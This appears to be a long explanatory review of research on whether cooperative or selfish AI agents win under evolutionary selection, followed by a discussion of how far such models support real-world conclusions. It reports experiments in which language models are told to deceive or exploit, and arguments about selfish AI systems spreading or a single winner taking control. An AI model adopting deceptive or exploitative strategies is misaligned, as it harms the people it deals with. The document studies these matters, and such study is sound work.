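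In three of the settings, agents could see one another's moral type, so selfish agents could not pose as cooperators. Hiding the types did not help selfish agents, because their aggression soon gave them away. Universal agents survived all four of these runs. Reciprocal agents sometimes mistook a cooperator for a selfish agent and refused to work with it, whereas universal agents helped without judging anyone. When food was scarce and types were visible, selfish agents sometimes attacked one another because they expected no help from each other.

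The competition was not winner-take-all. An average of 1.7 types survived each run, and an agent could gather plants without risk whenever any were available, no matter how far behind it was.

### Small groups and large groups

Willis and colleagues ask each model to describe a strategy in words and then turn it into a program. This separates the model's choice of strategy from its ability to follow a long game, and lets people inspect the program before anyone uses it. Large populations also take less computation to simulate, because the model doesn't have to answer in every round. Half the instructions are Collective, using words such as "altruistic" or "prosocial", and half are Selfish, using words such as "opportunistic". The researchers collected 9,216 programs for three games, each lasting 20 rounds.

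In the public goods game, contributions double and everyone shares them equally. In the collective risk game, everyone gains if at least half the group contributes. In the common resource game, players harvest a stock that regrows unless they take too much. Each generation, all 512 users play four games in random groups of 4 or 64. A user then compares payoffs with another user chosen at random and may copy that user's model and instruction. After a change, the user draws a new program written by the new model under the new instruction. The results below are averages from the end of 100 runs, each lasting 2,000 generations. Welfare is 0% at the worst possible total payoff and 100% at the best.

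| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Common resource | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

Without selection, mutation would keep Collective users at 50%. They exceed that only in the common resource game with groups of four, and mainly because of Gemini. Gemini users made up 84% of that population, 43% with Collective instructions and 41% with Selfish ones. Gemini's Selfish programs also preserve the resource well in small groups, so users who copied success were choosing Gemini more than they were choosing Collective instructions.

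Willis and colleagues suggest that small groups help because some happen to consist entirely of Collective agents and do very well. This would not be enough for agents that always contribute. When groups form at random, such an agent has, on average, about as many contributors among its partners as an agent that never contributes. In a public goods group of four, it gets back only 0.5 of each 1 it puts in, so it earns about 0.5 less per round on average. The programs, however, respond to one another. GPT's most typical Collective program contributes in the first round and continues as long as at least half the group contributed in the previous one. If 40% of users have such a program and the rest never contribute, about 52% of groups of four reach that threshold, but only about 7% of groups of 64 do. A contributor also loses more in the larger group, where it gets back only 0.03 of each 1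 instead of 0.5.

Playing 16 games per generation instead of four hardly changed the results. Stronger selection generally reduced the share of Collective users. The default selection strength, β = 1, is weak because the researchers rescale payoffs to run from 0 to 1.

This competition wasn't winner-take-all either, because users don't carry their payoffs into the next generation. Payoffs influence who copies whom, but users who are ahead get no extra resources. Selfish GPT users still reached 65% of the population in the public goods game with groups of 64, and 80% in the collective risk game.

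### Agreements and readable code

Tewolde and colleagues tell every model to maximise its own points, and ask which rules of interaction make cooperation the best way to do so. They use four games, including a prisoner's dilemma that is the donation game with b = 2, c = 1 and one unit added to every payoff. Two cooperators earn 2 each, two defectors earn 1 each, and when a defector meets a cooperator, the defector earns 3 and the cooperator 0. With no further rules, all the recent models defected almost every time. Defecting always earns more in such a game, so this shows that the models followed the instruction, not that they are selfish by disposition.

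Tewolde and colleagues then add one of four mechanisms:

- Under repetition, the same partners meet again with a probability of 80% after each round. If both will defect forever after any defection, a player who always cooperates can expect 10 points and one who defects immediately can expect 7.
- Under reputation, partners change every round, but each player sees its new partner's recent record.
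- Under mediation, players may hand their decision to a mediator with a published plan. The mediator could cooperate if both players delegate and defect if only one does. Delegating then never earns less than defecting.
- Under contracts, players agree to payments that depend on what they do. If a defector must pay 2 to a partner who cooperated, it keeps only 1 of its 3 points and cooperating pays better whatever the partner does.

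The models themselves propose the mediators and contracts and vote on them. The researchers pair the models in every combination and scale the scores so that universal defection gives 0 and universal cooperation gives 1. They then run the replicator equation for 1,000 steps, starting with equal population shares for each model.

| Mechanism | Average score with equal shares | After selection |
|---|---|---|
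| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, with the partner's record | 0.32 | not tested |
| Reputation, with records of earlier partners too | 0.23 | not tested |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

In theory, all four mechanisms can sustain full cooperation. Tewolde, in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, suggests that contracts and mediators do better in practice because they make the changed incentives easy to see, whereas a model has to interpret a reputation. More information about reputations lowered the scores. Tewolde warns that the study tests particular versions of each mechanism, and that a reputation system with an agreed social norm might rank higher.

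Selection raised the scores largely by removing models that used the mechanisms badly, especially GPT-4o. All the models had the same goal, so selection did not favour kinder goals. Under contracts, Gemini without reasoning at first averaged 1.14, more than it would have scored under full cooperation, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.56 and was sometimes "overly nice", as Tewolde and colleagues put it. The starting shares may also matter, because universal defection remains an equilibrium under every mechanism. Each model started at one sixth of the population, so the simulations don't show whether one capable cooperator could spread among defectors.

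Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner study a different kind of openness, in which agents submit programs that can read each other's code. A program can then make a visible commitment to cooperate only with programs that it predicts will cooperate back. To test whether language models can understand such code, the researchers gave them 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time.

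For the evolutionary test, Kimi-K2 wrote programs under one of three instructions. One was to maximise payoff, another added a ban on deceiving or exploiting, and the third encouraged deception where useful. Paired agents played ten matches of ten rounds and could rewrite their programs between matches. The researchers repeated this ten times and put the average payoffs into the replicator equation.

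In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, both the honest and the deceptive types are stable once common, so the starting shares decide which wins. In the Coin Game, two players move around a grid collecting coins. A player gains 1 for each coin of its own colour that it collects and loses 2 for each one its opponent takes. Here the plain payoff maximisers take over from every mixed starting point. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that cooperation is easier to program in the prisoner's dilemma, where a short strategy like tit-for-tat works well. The difference could also come from the training data, which contain many versions of tit-for-tat and probably few good programs for the Coin Game.

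Neither study models winner-take-all competition, because types spread according to average payoff and there is no prize for finishing first. A lead does grow in Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's prisoner's dilemma, but only because the honest and deceptive types each do well once they are common, as tit-for-tat and always-defect do in the five-round game. The theory behind CoopEval wouldn't apply to a contest for a single prize, because it requires an outcome that every player prefers to the one they would otherwise reach. If two agents care only about which of them gets an indivisible prize, no such outcome exists, since raising one agent's chance lowers the other's.

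### Programs that steal from and overwrite one another

Jha and colleagues start with programs of 32 random bytes. In each round, every program receives 24 units of energy and is paired with another. The two share a loop of memory in which either can rewrite the other. Each instruction a program runs uses one unit of energy, and the more energy a program has relative to its partner, the faster it runs. Programs that copy themselves over their partners emerge by chance and spread.

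One instruction, STEAL, takes energy from the partner but wastes a fifth of it. A program that passes up a chance to steal 10 units gives up 8 and saves its partner 10, so refraining is a donation game with b = 10 and c = 8. The baseline model predicts that thieves will take over a population that mixes at random, but stealing stayed rare. When the researchers made stealing easier to evolve and varied the settings, the average share of thieves ranged from 17% to 21% across levels of waste, and from 8% to 31% across amounts per theft. The programs are "cooperative" only in a limited sense, because even one that never steals reproduces by erasing its partner.

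Jha and colleagues explain the result partly by starvation, because a program that drains the pair's energy may be unable to finish copying itself. Waste alone isn't enough, though, as they show with a simpler model. Two cooperators gain 2 each, two defectors lose 0.5 each, and when a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gains 3.5 and the cooperator loses 2. Agents keep their energy between meetings, and the one with more energy tends to overwrite the other. Everything then depends on when the model compares their energy:

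| Order of events | Type that takes over |
|---|---|
| Interact, compare energy, copy | Defectors |
| Compare energy, interact, copy | Cooperators |
| Compare energy, copy, interact | Cooperators |

If the comparison comes after the interaction, a defector has just gained 5.5 units on the cooperator it faces and will usually overwrite it. If the comparison comes first, the defector's gain is too late to affect the outcome. If an overwritten agent keeps its energy, a mixed pair then ends up with 1.5 extra units, all held by whichever type wins. Cooperators gain overall because a pair of them adds 4 units and a pair of defectors loses 1. If copying also comes before the interaction, both partners are the same type when they interact, so assortment is complete even though the agents met at random. Most evolutionary models compare payoffs after the interaction, usually with no discussion of the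 choice.

When some places supplied far more energy than others, randomly mixed populations produced only simple programs with little energy, while programs that met only their neighbours on a grid kept more energy and became more complex. In another test, programs earned energy by solving sums. Two programs earned 6 units of reward each if both solved a joint problem, and 5 each if they solved separate ones. If one program solved the joint problem and its partner then solved its own, the partner earned 7 and the first program earned 2. The programs mostly evolved to solve the joint problem, and did so more often on the grid.

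This study comes closest of the five to winner-take-all competition. A program can lose its entire code in an encounter, and a lead in energy gives a disproportionate advantage. A program with 60% of a pair's energy has a 60% chance of running each instruction. If copying takes 11 instructions and the first to finish wins, that program wins 83% of the time, equivalent to a contest with a decisiveness of about 3.8. But no program can store more than 255 units of energy, and in the basic version every program receives new energy each round, so a single program can't build its lead into control of the population.

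### Whether the agents can follow the game

A program does what its code specifies, but a language model that chooses a move each round may give a valid answer without having understood the situation. Pham and colleagues therefore questioned a model about their AI race before interpreting any races. The model, Qwen2.5-7B, is small and dates from 2024. Over 685 answers, it scored as follows:

| Task | Correct |
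|---|---|
| Recalling the rules | 97% |
| Looking up the payoff for one round | 100% |
| Working out the final result | 53% |
| Reconstructing the current state of the race | 37% |
| Updating the state after a move | 22% |
| Calculating an expected payoff | 17% |

This model would have passed a test of rule recall alone. Its weaknesses matter most for planning, because the software gives each agent the state of the race before every move, but the agent must work out where a move would lead. Showing the model a correct calculation raised its accuracy from 52% to 76%.

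Pham and colleagues also rephrased 41 questions. The answer changed for 12 of them, but only three went from right to wrong or the reverse. This is little reassurance, because many answers were wrong under both wordings. Reversing the order of the answer options in seven questions changed nothing.

The model's play was also unstable. When the prompt listed the immediate consequences of each move, Unsafe choices rose from 52% to 61%, though the uncertainty ranges overlap. Another test replaced the words Safe and Unsafe with the letters P and Q and described the race through several stories. Six of the stories changed the model's behaviour when P meant Safe, but none did when Q meant Safe. The choice of letter should make no difference, but the test did not fully separate its effect from differences between repetitions. The model also failed the comprehension test for this version, with only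 12.5% of its state updates correct.

The audit didn't cover the seven newer models whose races Pham and colleagues compare with human play. Those models may understand the race much better, but only a separate audit could show that. None of the other studies in which language models choose their own moves reports a comparable test of whether the models can track the game.

### Games the models already know

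Language models' training data includes a great deal about the prisoner's dilemma, including that tit-for-tat won Axelrod's tournaments. An agent that cooperates and retaliates may therefore be reproducing a strategy from its training data instead of responding to its payoffs. Tewolde and colleagues found that models did best in the prisoner's dilemma, and suspect this is because the game is simple or appears often in the training data.

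The simplest precaution against models answering from memory is to disguise the game. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) asks models to choose blue or yellow, without naming the game or mentioning prisoners. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner replaced every name in their 239 programs with random text, which reduced Kimi-K2's accuracy only from 87% to 83% when it reasoned step by step. Disguise can't rule out memory entirely, since a model might still recognise the structure of a familiar program.

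Changing the payoffs is a stronger test. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) describes versions of famous games in which the usual answer is no longer the most profitable. In the donation game, a modeller could pay the helper 1 for helping instead of charging 1. An agent that follows its payoffs should then help in every round, while one that plays tit-for-tat from memory will still refuse to help a defector and earn less as a result.

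The same researchers also ask models to name the game, outside the session where they play it. The answer is useful but doesn't settle whether memory explains how a model plays. In *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026), a Gemini 3.1 model recognised one disguised version of noughts and crosses in only a quarter of its games, yet played it almost perfectly.

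### Instructions, wording and copies

In most of these populations, researchers told the agents to be selfish or kind, so selection acts on instructions. Zhou and colleagues checked that behaviour matched the instructions by having GPT-5 guess each agent's moral type from its actions, which it did correctly 89% of the time. The types are therefore distinct, but the simulation shows how agents that follow each instruction fare, and doesn't show how the model would behave without one.

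The same instruction can mean different things to different models. In the tests by Willis and colleagues, Collective programs for the public goods game cooperated in 68% of situations when Claude wrote them, but in 39% when Gemini did. The researchers used four synonyms for each attitude. In the common resource game, programs written under one of these, "collective", resembled the Selfish programs more than they resembled the other Collective ones, for all three models. Instructions can also dominate a model's behaviour. In the AI race, Pham and colleagues found that changing an agent's description from the most cautious to the most risk-loving raised Unsafe choices by between 50 and 98 percentage points, depending on the model, whereas people's own attitudes to risk had not predicted how they raced.

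The layout of a prompt can matter as much as its content. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) told agents in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma to be strategic and maximise their payoff, writing the instruction as a paragraph, a bulleted list or a table. With GPT-5.2, the cooperation rate differed by up to 76 percentage points between layouts. This is larger than any gap between Collective and Selfish programs in the study by Willis and colleagues, although the games and models differ. The same change moved another model's cooperation rate by one point, so we can learn little about one model's sensitivity to layout by testing another.

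Language can have a similar effect. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) reports that models which did well in a repeated prisoner's dilemma in English often did badly in Vietnamese, and vice versa. When the payoffs were also cut to a tenth, Claude 3.5 Haiku seemed to misread the units and maximised its penalties.

Ye and colleagues argue that stronger claims from a simulation require more checks. Researchers who use a simulation only to suggest a hypothesis should still vary the prompt, the random numbers and the model. Those who use one to explain why an outcome occurs should also vary the agents' memory, how they interact, their environment and the measure of success. Policy advice requires the most checks. Testing many variations raises the risk of false positives, which *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) addresses by adjusting its significance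 tests for the number of comparisons. Zhou and colleagues rewrote their prompts and tried two other models, but only in the baseline setting. The rewrites tested whether agents still acted according to type, but not whether the same types survived.

A population of copies also has less variety than its size suggests. Pham and colleagues sorted 760 race histories into 11 common patterns. All 11 occurred among the human participants, but every history from Claude Opus 5 fell into two, and 95% of those from GPT-5-nano fell into three. Willis and colleagues recorded how each program responds to 5,461 possible histories, but the programs in each set of 512 vary along only about two to five independent dimensions. Selection can't favour an exploiter that the model never writes, so cooperation may look stable only because the population contains no exploiter to test it.

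Agents running on the same model also make the same errors. If a change of layout turns one agent from a cooperator into a defector, it probably does the same to every agent on that model, and a thousand runs will all give the same wrong result. For a claim about language models in general, the number of models therefore matters more than the number of agents or runs. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's evolutionary test used one model, the study by Willis and colleagues used three, and CoopEval used six, two of which are the same Gemini model with and without reasoning. Testing every instruction with every model, as Willis and colleagues did, at least shows whether an agent won because of its instruction or its model.

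Copies may also cooperate because each predicts that the others will make the same choice, but this would not help them in a mixed population. Tewolde reports that current models generally cooperate more when told that a partner makes similar decisions, but they overestimate their similarity to other models. It made little difference whether the similarity score came from a meaningful test or random controls, so a defector that could supply a false score might exploit them.

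## What a model's result can and cannot establish

A thousand runs with copies of one language model can all repeat the same error, so the number of runs is a poor guide to how much a result establishes. Whether the result is sufficient evidence depends more on the conclusion someone draws from it. For example, one small model can be enough to refute a sweeping claim but useless for forecasting a market.

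### Four grades of conclusion

| Conclusion | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A universal claim is false | One case that meets the claim's conditions and ends differently | Tit-for-tat beats always-defect in the five-round game from any share above one eighth |
| Certain assumptions are enough for a result | A derivation | With b = 3, c = 1 and r = 0.4, cooperators earn 0.2 more than defectors at every share |
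| Certain quantities decide the winner | A threshold | Cooperators spread if r exceeds c/b |
| A particular outcome will happen | Measured quantities, and evidence that the mechanism operates | A prediction of which firms will hold a market in five years |

A single counterexample refutes the claim that selfish agents always win, provided it meets the conditions the speaker had in mind. The five-round game is irrelevant if the speaker meant single encounters between strangers. Where the game does apply, it shows only that selfish agents can lose, and they may still have won every real contest so far.

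A derivation shows that its assumptions are enough to produce its result, but other assumptions may produce it too. Tit-for-tat can win without assortment, so we can't infer assortment from cooperators' success. A threshold is more useful to an investigator because it shows what to measure, in this case r as well as b and c.

Forecasts are much harder. In the 2026 race experiment, the model with strong selection made predictions far from what people did, even though its algebra was correct.

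### From a model's world to the real one

Most models of cooperation offer what philosophers of science call a how-possibly explanation, an account of one way something could come about. Retaliation, assortment and risk pooling can each produce agents that share, and a correct derivation for one does not rule out the others. A laboratory experiment, rather than a model, cast doubt on risk pooling.

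In *Credible Worlds* (2000), the economist Robert Sugden argues that a model can sometimes support more than "this could happen". He examines two famous models that almost all economists find informative, although neither resembles any real place. In George Akerlof's used-car market, only sellers know the quality of their cars, and buyers value each car at one and a half times what it is worth to its owner. At a price of 1,000, only owners who value their cars at 1,000 or less are willing to sell. These cars are worth 500 on average to their owners and 750 to buyers, so nobody buys. The same happens at every price. In Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, coins of two kinds sit on a chequerboard, and a coin moves if, for example, fewer than a third of its neighbours are of its own kind. Sharply segregated neighbourhoods emerge even though the rule allows mixed ones.

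It is tempting to treat the unrealistic assumptions as conditions attached to the conclusion. But then Schelling would have shown only that *if* people lived on chequerboards, came in two kinds and moved by this rule, they would end up segregated. As Sugden points out, that is a theorem and not a claim about cities. To reach real cities, the reader has to make an inductive leap, and Sugden distinguishes three. All start from a model in which some factor causes some regularity:

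- **Explanation:** the factor and the regularity both occur in the world, so the factor probably causes the regularity there too.
- **Prediction:** the factor occurs in the world, so the regularity probably will.
- **Abduction:** the regularity occurs in the world, so the factor is probably present.

Of the two essays about AI, Vendrov's offers an explanation and Hendrycks's a prediction. Vendrov observes that termites coordinate and that they dominate insect biomass, and infers that the coordination caused the dominance. This inference fails if something else made termites abundant. Hendrycks predicts that selfish behaviour will follow among AI systems because they vary, inherit traits, and some are copied more than others. The prediction would be wrong if something else, such as deliberate breeding, overrode that tendency.

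Sugden argues that such inferences are more reasonable when the model describes a world that could be real, given what we know about how things work. He compares the model to a realistic novel, whose characters never existed but behave as such people would. People already use what they know about Baltimore and Detroit to draw conclusions about Cleveland, and Sugden thinks they can use an imaginary city in the same way. The model's assumptions must be consistent with what is known about causes and with one another. If agents are brilliant in one respect and dim in another for no stated reason, readers may suspect that the model's author chose the assumptions to get the result. That is a fair criticism of the simulations in which the Bayesian Reciprocator infers its partners' motives but its selfish rival can't think beyond the present interaction.

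Sugden admits that he can't fully say what makes a model credible. His later paper *Credible worlds, capacities and mechanisms* defends the account against two alternatives: that models isolate the separate powers of individual causes, and that they merely explore concepts. Credibility seems useful for screening models, but it can't settle a dispute like the one between Vendrov and Hendrycks, because it is credible that firms would copy whichever AI earns most and also credible that they would copy whichever AI their partners trust.

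### Robustness and the assumption everyone shares

Modellers often argue that a result applies to the real world by showing that it survives changes to the model. The biologist Richard Levins summed up this strategy in 1966 when he wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". If several models with different false assumptions give the same result, that result presumably doesn't depend on any one of those assumptions.

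Weisberg (2005), in *Robustness Analysis*, turns the motto into a procedure and illustrates it with an example from ecology. In the simplest model of predators and prey, the average number of predators is r/a and the average number of prey is m/(ab), where r is the growth rate of the prey, m the death rate of the predators, a the rate of capture and b the rate at which captured prey become new predators. (These r and b are not the ones used for assortment and the donation game.) With r = 1, m = 0.5, a = 0.1 and b = 0.5, both averages are 10. A pesticide that harms both species might lower r to 0.8 and raise m to 0.7. The averages would then be 8 predators and 14 prey, so the pesticide would increase the pest population. Adding a limit of 100 on the prey population changes much of the model's behaviour, but the pesticide still raises the prey from 10 to 14 and cuts the predators from 9 to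 about 7.

In Weisberg's procedure, the modeller finds a result that varied models share, finds the structure in them that produces it, interprets that structure as something in the world, and then looks for conditions under which the structure doesn't produce the result. This yields a "robust theorem" of the form "other things being equal, if this structure is present, this result will follow."

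The procedure also works for cooperation. Whenever defectors never help, cooperators' average payoff minus defectors' is

b × (help cooperators receive − help defectors receive) − c × (help cooperators give).

In all three models, cooperators spread when the extra help they receive is worth more than the help they give. With b = 3 and c = 1, the difference under assortment is 3r − 1, because cooperators receive r more acts of help than defectors and give one. In the five-round game, a tit-for-tat agent receives 4x more acts than a defector and gives 1 + 4x, so the difference is 8x − 1. Agents that recognise and help only their own kind receive x acts and give x, so the difference is 2x if there are no impostors.

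The agreement among the three models is weaker evidence than it seems, because they all assume that types spread according to average payoff. If only the top scorer in a large group leaves successors, an r just above one third is far from enough. Adding more models that compare averages would not have revealed this.

The philosophers Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober raised the general objection in 1993 that agreement between models may reflect something the models have in common and nothing about the world. Houkes, Šešelja and Vaesen illustrate the problem in *Robustness analysis* (2023) with a version of Schelling's model in which agents look further than their immediate neighbours. Even if segregation appears at every range of vision, this is evidence about real cities only if there is reason to think that one of these models is right about them. Models also can't be fully independent, because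 they need to share their central assumptions to count as models of the same thing.

Weisberg accepts that agreement between models doesn't confirm a robust theorem. The theorem is instead supported by earlier successes in representing similar systems with the same mathematics. Before applying it to a real case, the investigator must still show that the structure it assumes is present and that nothing else overrides it. Odenbaugh and Alexandrova's *Buyer beware* (2011) goes further and calls robustness analysis a method of discovery rather than confirmation. Houkes and colleagues report other philosophers' reply that it can still raise confidence by showing that a result doesn't depend on a particular false simplifying assumption, such as an infinite population. This works only if the remaining assumptions are reasonably realistic.

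In *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness*, the most recent defence of confirmatory robustness, Lehtinen argues that when a modeller derives a result without an assumption that had seemed necessary, it is rational to become more confident that the remaining assumptions are responsible. But this extra confidence concerns only the models. A result gains support from evidence only if it depends on the same assumptions as another result that observation has confirmed, and even then the gain may be small. Lehtinen also describes how climate scientists run their models without the rise in carbon dioxide and find that the models can't reproduce the observed warming. Running a model without the mechanism that is supposed to help cooperators is the same kind of test, and it is informative if cooperation then fails to appear.

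Houkes and colleagues think that failures of robustness can be as valuable as successes. Cooperation on Nowak and May's grid, for instance, proved fragile, which drew attention to the timing of updates and the copying rule. Houkes and colleagues distinguish changes to a model's numerical values, to its assumptions and to its method of representing the problem. Authors most often report changes of the first kind, which leave the model's assumptions untested.

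### Why a large basin is not a high probability

Some modellers count the starting points from which cooperation wins. The philosopher Brian Skyrms used this approach to explain why people tend to divide things equally. Two players each demand a share of a cake and get what they ask for, unless the demands total more than the whole cake, in which case both get nothing. If agents can demand a third, a half or two thirds, a population that always demands half is stable. An even mixture of modest agents, who demand a third, and greedy ones, who demand two thirds, is also stable. Both types average a third of a cake, while a newcomer who demands half gets it only when matched with a modest agent and so averages a quarter.

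In the replicator equation, equal division has the larger basin of attraction. D'Arms, Batterman and Górny (1998), in *Game Theoretic Explanations and the Evolution of Justice*, point out that this makes it the more likely outcome only if every starting mixture is equally probable. Nothing in the model supports that assumption, and the five-round game shows how much depends on it. Tit-for-tat wins from any share above 12.5%:

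| How likely the starting shares are | Chance that tit-for-tat wins |
|---|---|
| Every share from 0 to 100% equally likely | 87.5% |
| Every tenfold change in the ratio of tit-for-tat to defectors equally likely, from 1:1,000 to 1,000:1 | 64% |
| Every share from 0 to 20% equally likely | 37.5% |
| Always 1% | 0% |

The basin of attraction is the same in every row. Only the first row uses the basin's size as a probability, and a new type of agent is more likely to start as described in the last row.

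Their main objection is to how Skyrms enlarged the basin. He added assortment of 0.2 for all three types, and the unfair mixture almost disappeared. At that level, the modest and the greedy settle at 62.5% and 37.5% and average a third of a cake each, but a rare agent who demands half averages 0.35 of a cake and so spreads. Any assortment above one sixth lets such an agent spread.

Greedy agents have no obvious reason to seek one another out, since they get nothing from meeting. D'Arms and colleagues allow that relatives might cluster, but Skyrms also wanted the explanation to cover people who choose their strategies deliberately. If only agents who demand half seek their own kind, a rare agent of this type gets 0.30 on average, and the unfair mixture is stable again. In simulations, D'Arms and colleagues then let greedy agents avoid one another, which enlarged the basin of the unfair mixture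 by about 67%. Reducing agents' payoffs for being choosy about partners enlarged it by roughly another 13%.

D'Arms and colleagues propose that an evolutionary explanation of behaviour should be robust, flexible and representative. A flexible explanation can work through several mechanisms, and a representative one models a game that occurs often enough in life. A robust explanation is still inadequate if people rarely play the game. Axelrod argued that soldiers who avoided shooting at one another in the trenches of the First World War were playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma. D'Arms and colleagues doubt this, because the men at the front had no obvious reason to want to shoot first.

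J. McKenzie Alexander replied in *Evolutionary explanations of distributive justice* with a model in which agents have positions in space, and fair division emerges more robustly than in either earlier model. This answers the complaint about assortment well, since agents who deal with and copy their neighbours end up among their own kind without seeking anyone out. It doesn't answer the point about probability. The choice of weights matters less when a basin covers almost every starting point, but the modeller still has to show that real populations start inside it and that the model's rules apply to them.

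### One claim rewritten

"Cooperative agents outcompete selfish ones" is too vague to be true or false. The strongest statement that the assortment threshold supports is this:

*In a very large population of agents that either always help or never help, where each act of help costs the helper c and gives one partner b whatever that partner does, and where types spread according to average payoff, helpers gain share if r is above c/b and lose share if it is below.*

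If r stays above c/b as the helpers become more common, they take over from any starting share. The statement contains nothing about motives, about agents that retaliate or deceive, or about contests that only the top scorer wins. Applying it to firms or AI systems requires the following measurements:

- The cost and benefit of an act of help, in whatever unit determines which agents multiply. For a firm this might be profit available for reinvestment, and for an AI system the number of copies in use. User ratings matter only if deployment follows them.
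- Whether help is worth more when it is mutual. If two firms that share data both gain something that neither could get from one-sided sharing, c/b is the wrong threshold.
- How often each type receives help from cooperators. Contracts and interaction logs may show this, but a safety fix that a firm publishes for everyone reaches both types equally and adds nothing to r.
- How r changes as cooperators become more common.
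- How success leads to copying, and in particular whether a narrow win counts as much as a wide one.
- How reliably copies keep the behaviour. At r = 0.4 the cooperators' advantage is 0.2 per unit of time, so they die out if they turn into defectors at a higher rate than that.
- Which other types are present, above all impostors.

Even the simplest of these takes a lot of data. Suppose an investigator observes 100 dealings by cooperators, 62 of them with other cooperators, and 100 by defectors, 24 of them with cooperators. The estimate of r is 0.38, above one third. But if the dealings are independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.25 to 0.51, so the data don't show which type will spread. If the true value is 0.38, the investigator would need about 740 dealings by each type for an interval centred on 0.38 to exclude one third, even if b and c were known exactly.

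### Whether the competition will continue

A forecast also assumes that selection continues for long enough. If r is 0.4, cooperators need 46 units of time to grow from 1% to 99%. If something stops the competition after 20 units, they will have reached only 36%.

Guive Assadi of the Centre for the Governance of AI considers what could stop it. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, defines an evolutionary future as one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. The rise of farming is his historical example. Early farmers were less healthy than hunter-gatherers, but their land fed more people, so they tended to win fights over territory. Assadi identifies three conditions that could prevent such a future:

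- A world government could ban practices that give an advantage but have bad long-run effects.
- Strong coordination among many parties could achieve the same without a central authority. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya in Turkey limited licences, drew lots for fishing spots and moved along one spot each day, and they enforced the scheme themselves.
- A strong advantage for defenders over attackers could let each community ignore its competitors and live as it likes.

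Any of these would make it possible to end unrestrained competition, but none would guarantee it. A world government might let competition continue, or collapse after a million years and leave most of the future to its successors. Assadi therefore uses the conditions to set a minimum probability for an evolutionary future. If such a future is inevitable without them, it is at least as likely as all three failing to arise. For someone who gives each condition a 50% chance even if the others fail, the minimum is 12.5%. With 80% for each, it falls to 0.8%. The argument is valid, but the minimum is only as reliable as the three guesses, and the premise of inevitability is debatable.

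Winner-take-all competition may bring about the first condition, because a country that outgrows all the others, as in Davidson's argument, could conquer them. A single winner would end the selection in the models, and the future would then depend on what that winner wanted. As Assadi notes, competition might already have shaped those wants, so stopping it late would not undo that.

### A checklist for judging a paper

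- Did the authors assume the conclusion? Look for a rule that gives one side its advantage directly, such as a faster growth rate for altruists or a definition of attack that includes permanent victory. Then look for a run without the supposed mechanism, and for one in which the two sides swap starting positions.
- Which rivals are missing? If cooperators win, look for equally capable exploiters, impostors and unconditional cooperators. If selfish agents win, look for cooperators that can retaliate and choose their partners.
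- How did the authors choose the parameters? A result at one selection strength, one growth exponent or one starting share may hold nowhere else. A paper should report where the winner changes, and give a reason for thinking that real cases lie on one side of that point.
- Do the authors infer values from behaviour? Altruists, followers of Kant's rule and selfish agents that expect retaliation may all help. To tell them apart, the authors need situations in which they would act differently, such as a known final round or a game in which altruism and Kant's rule recommend different moves.
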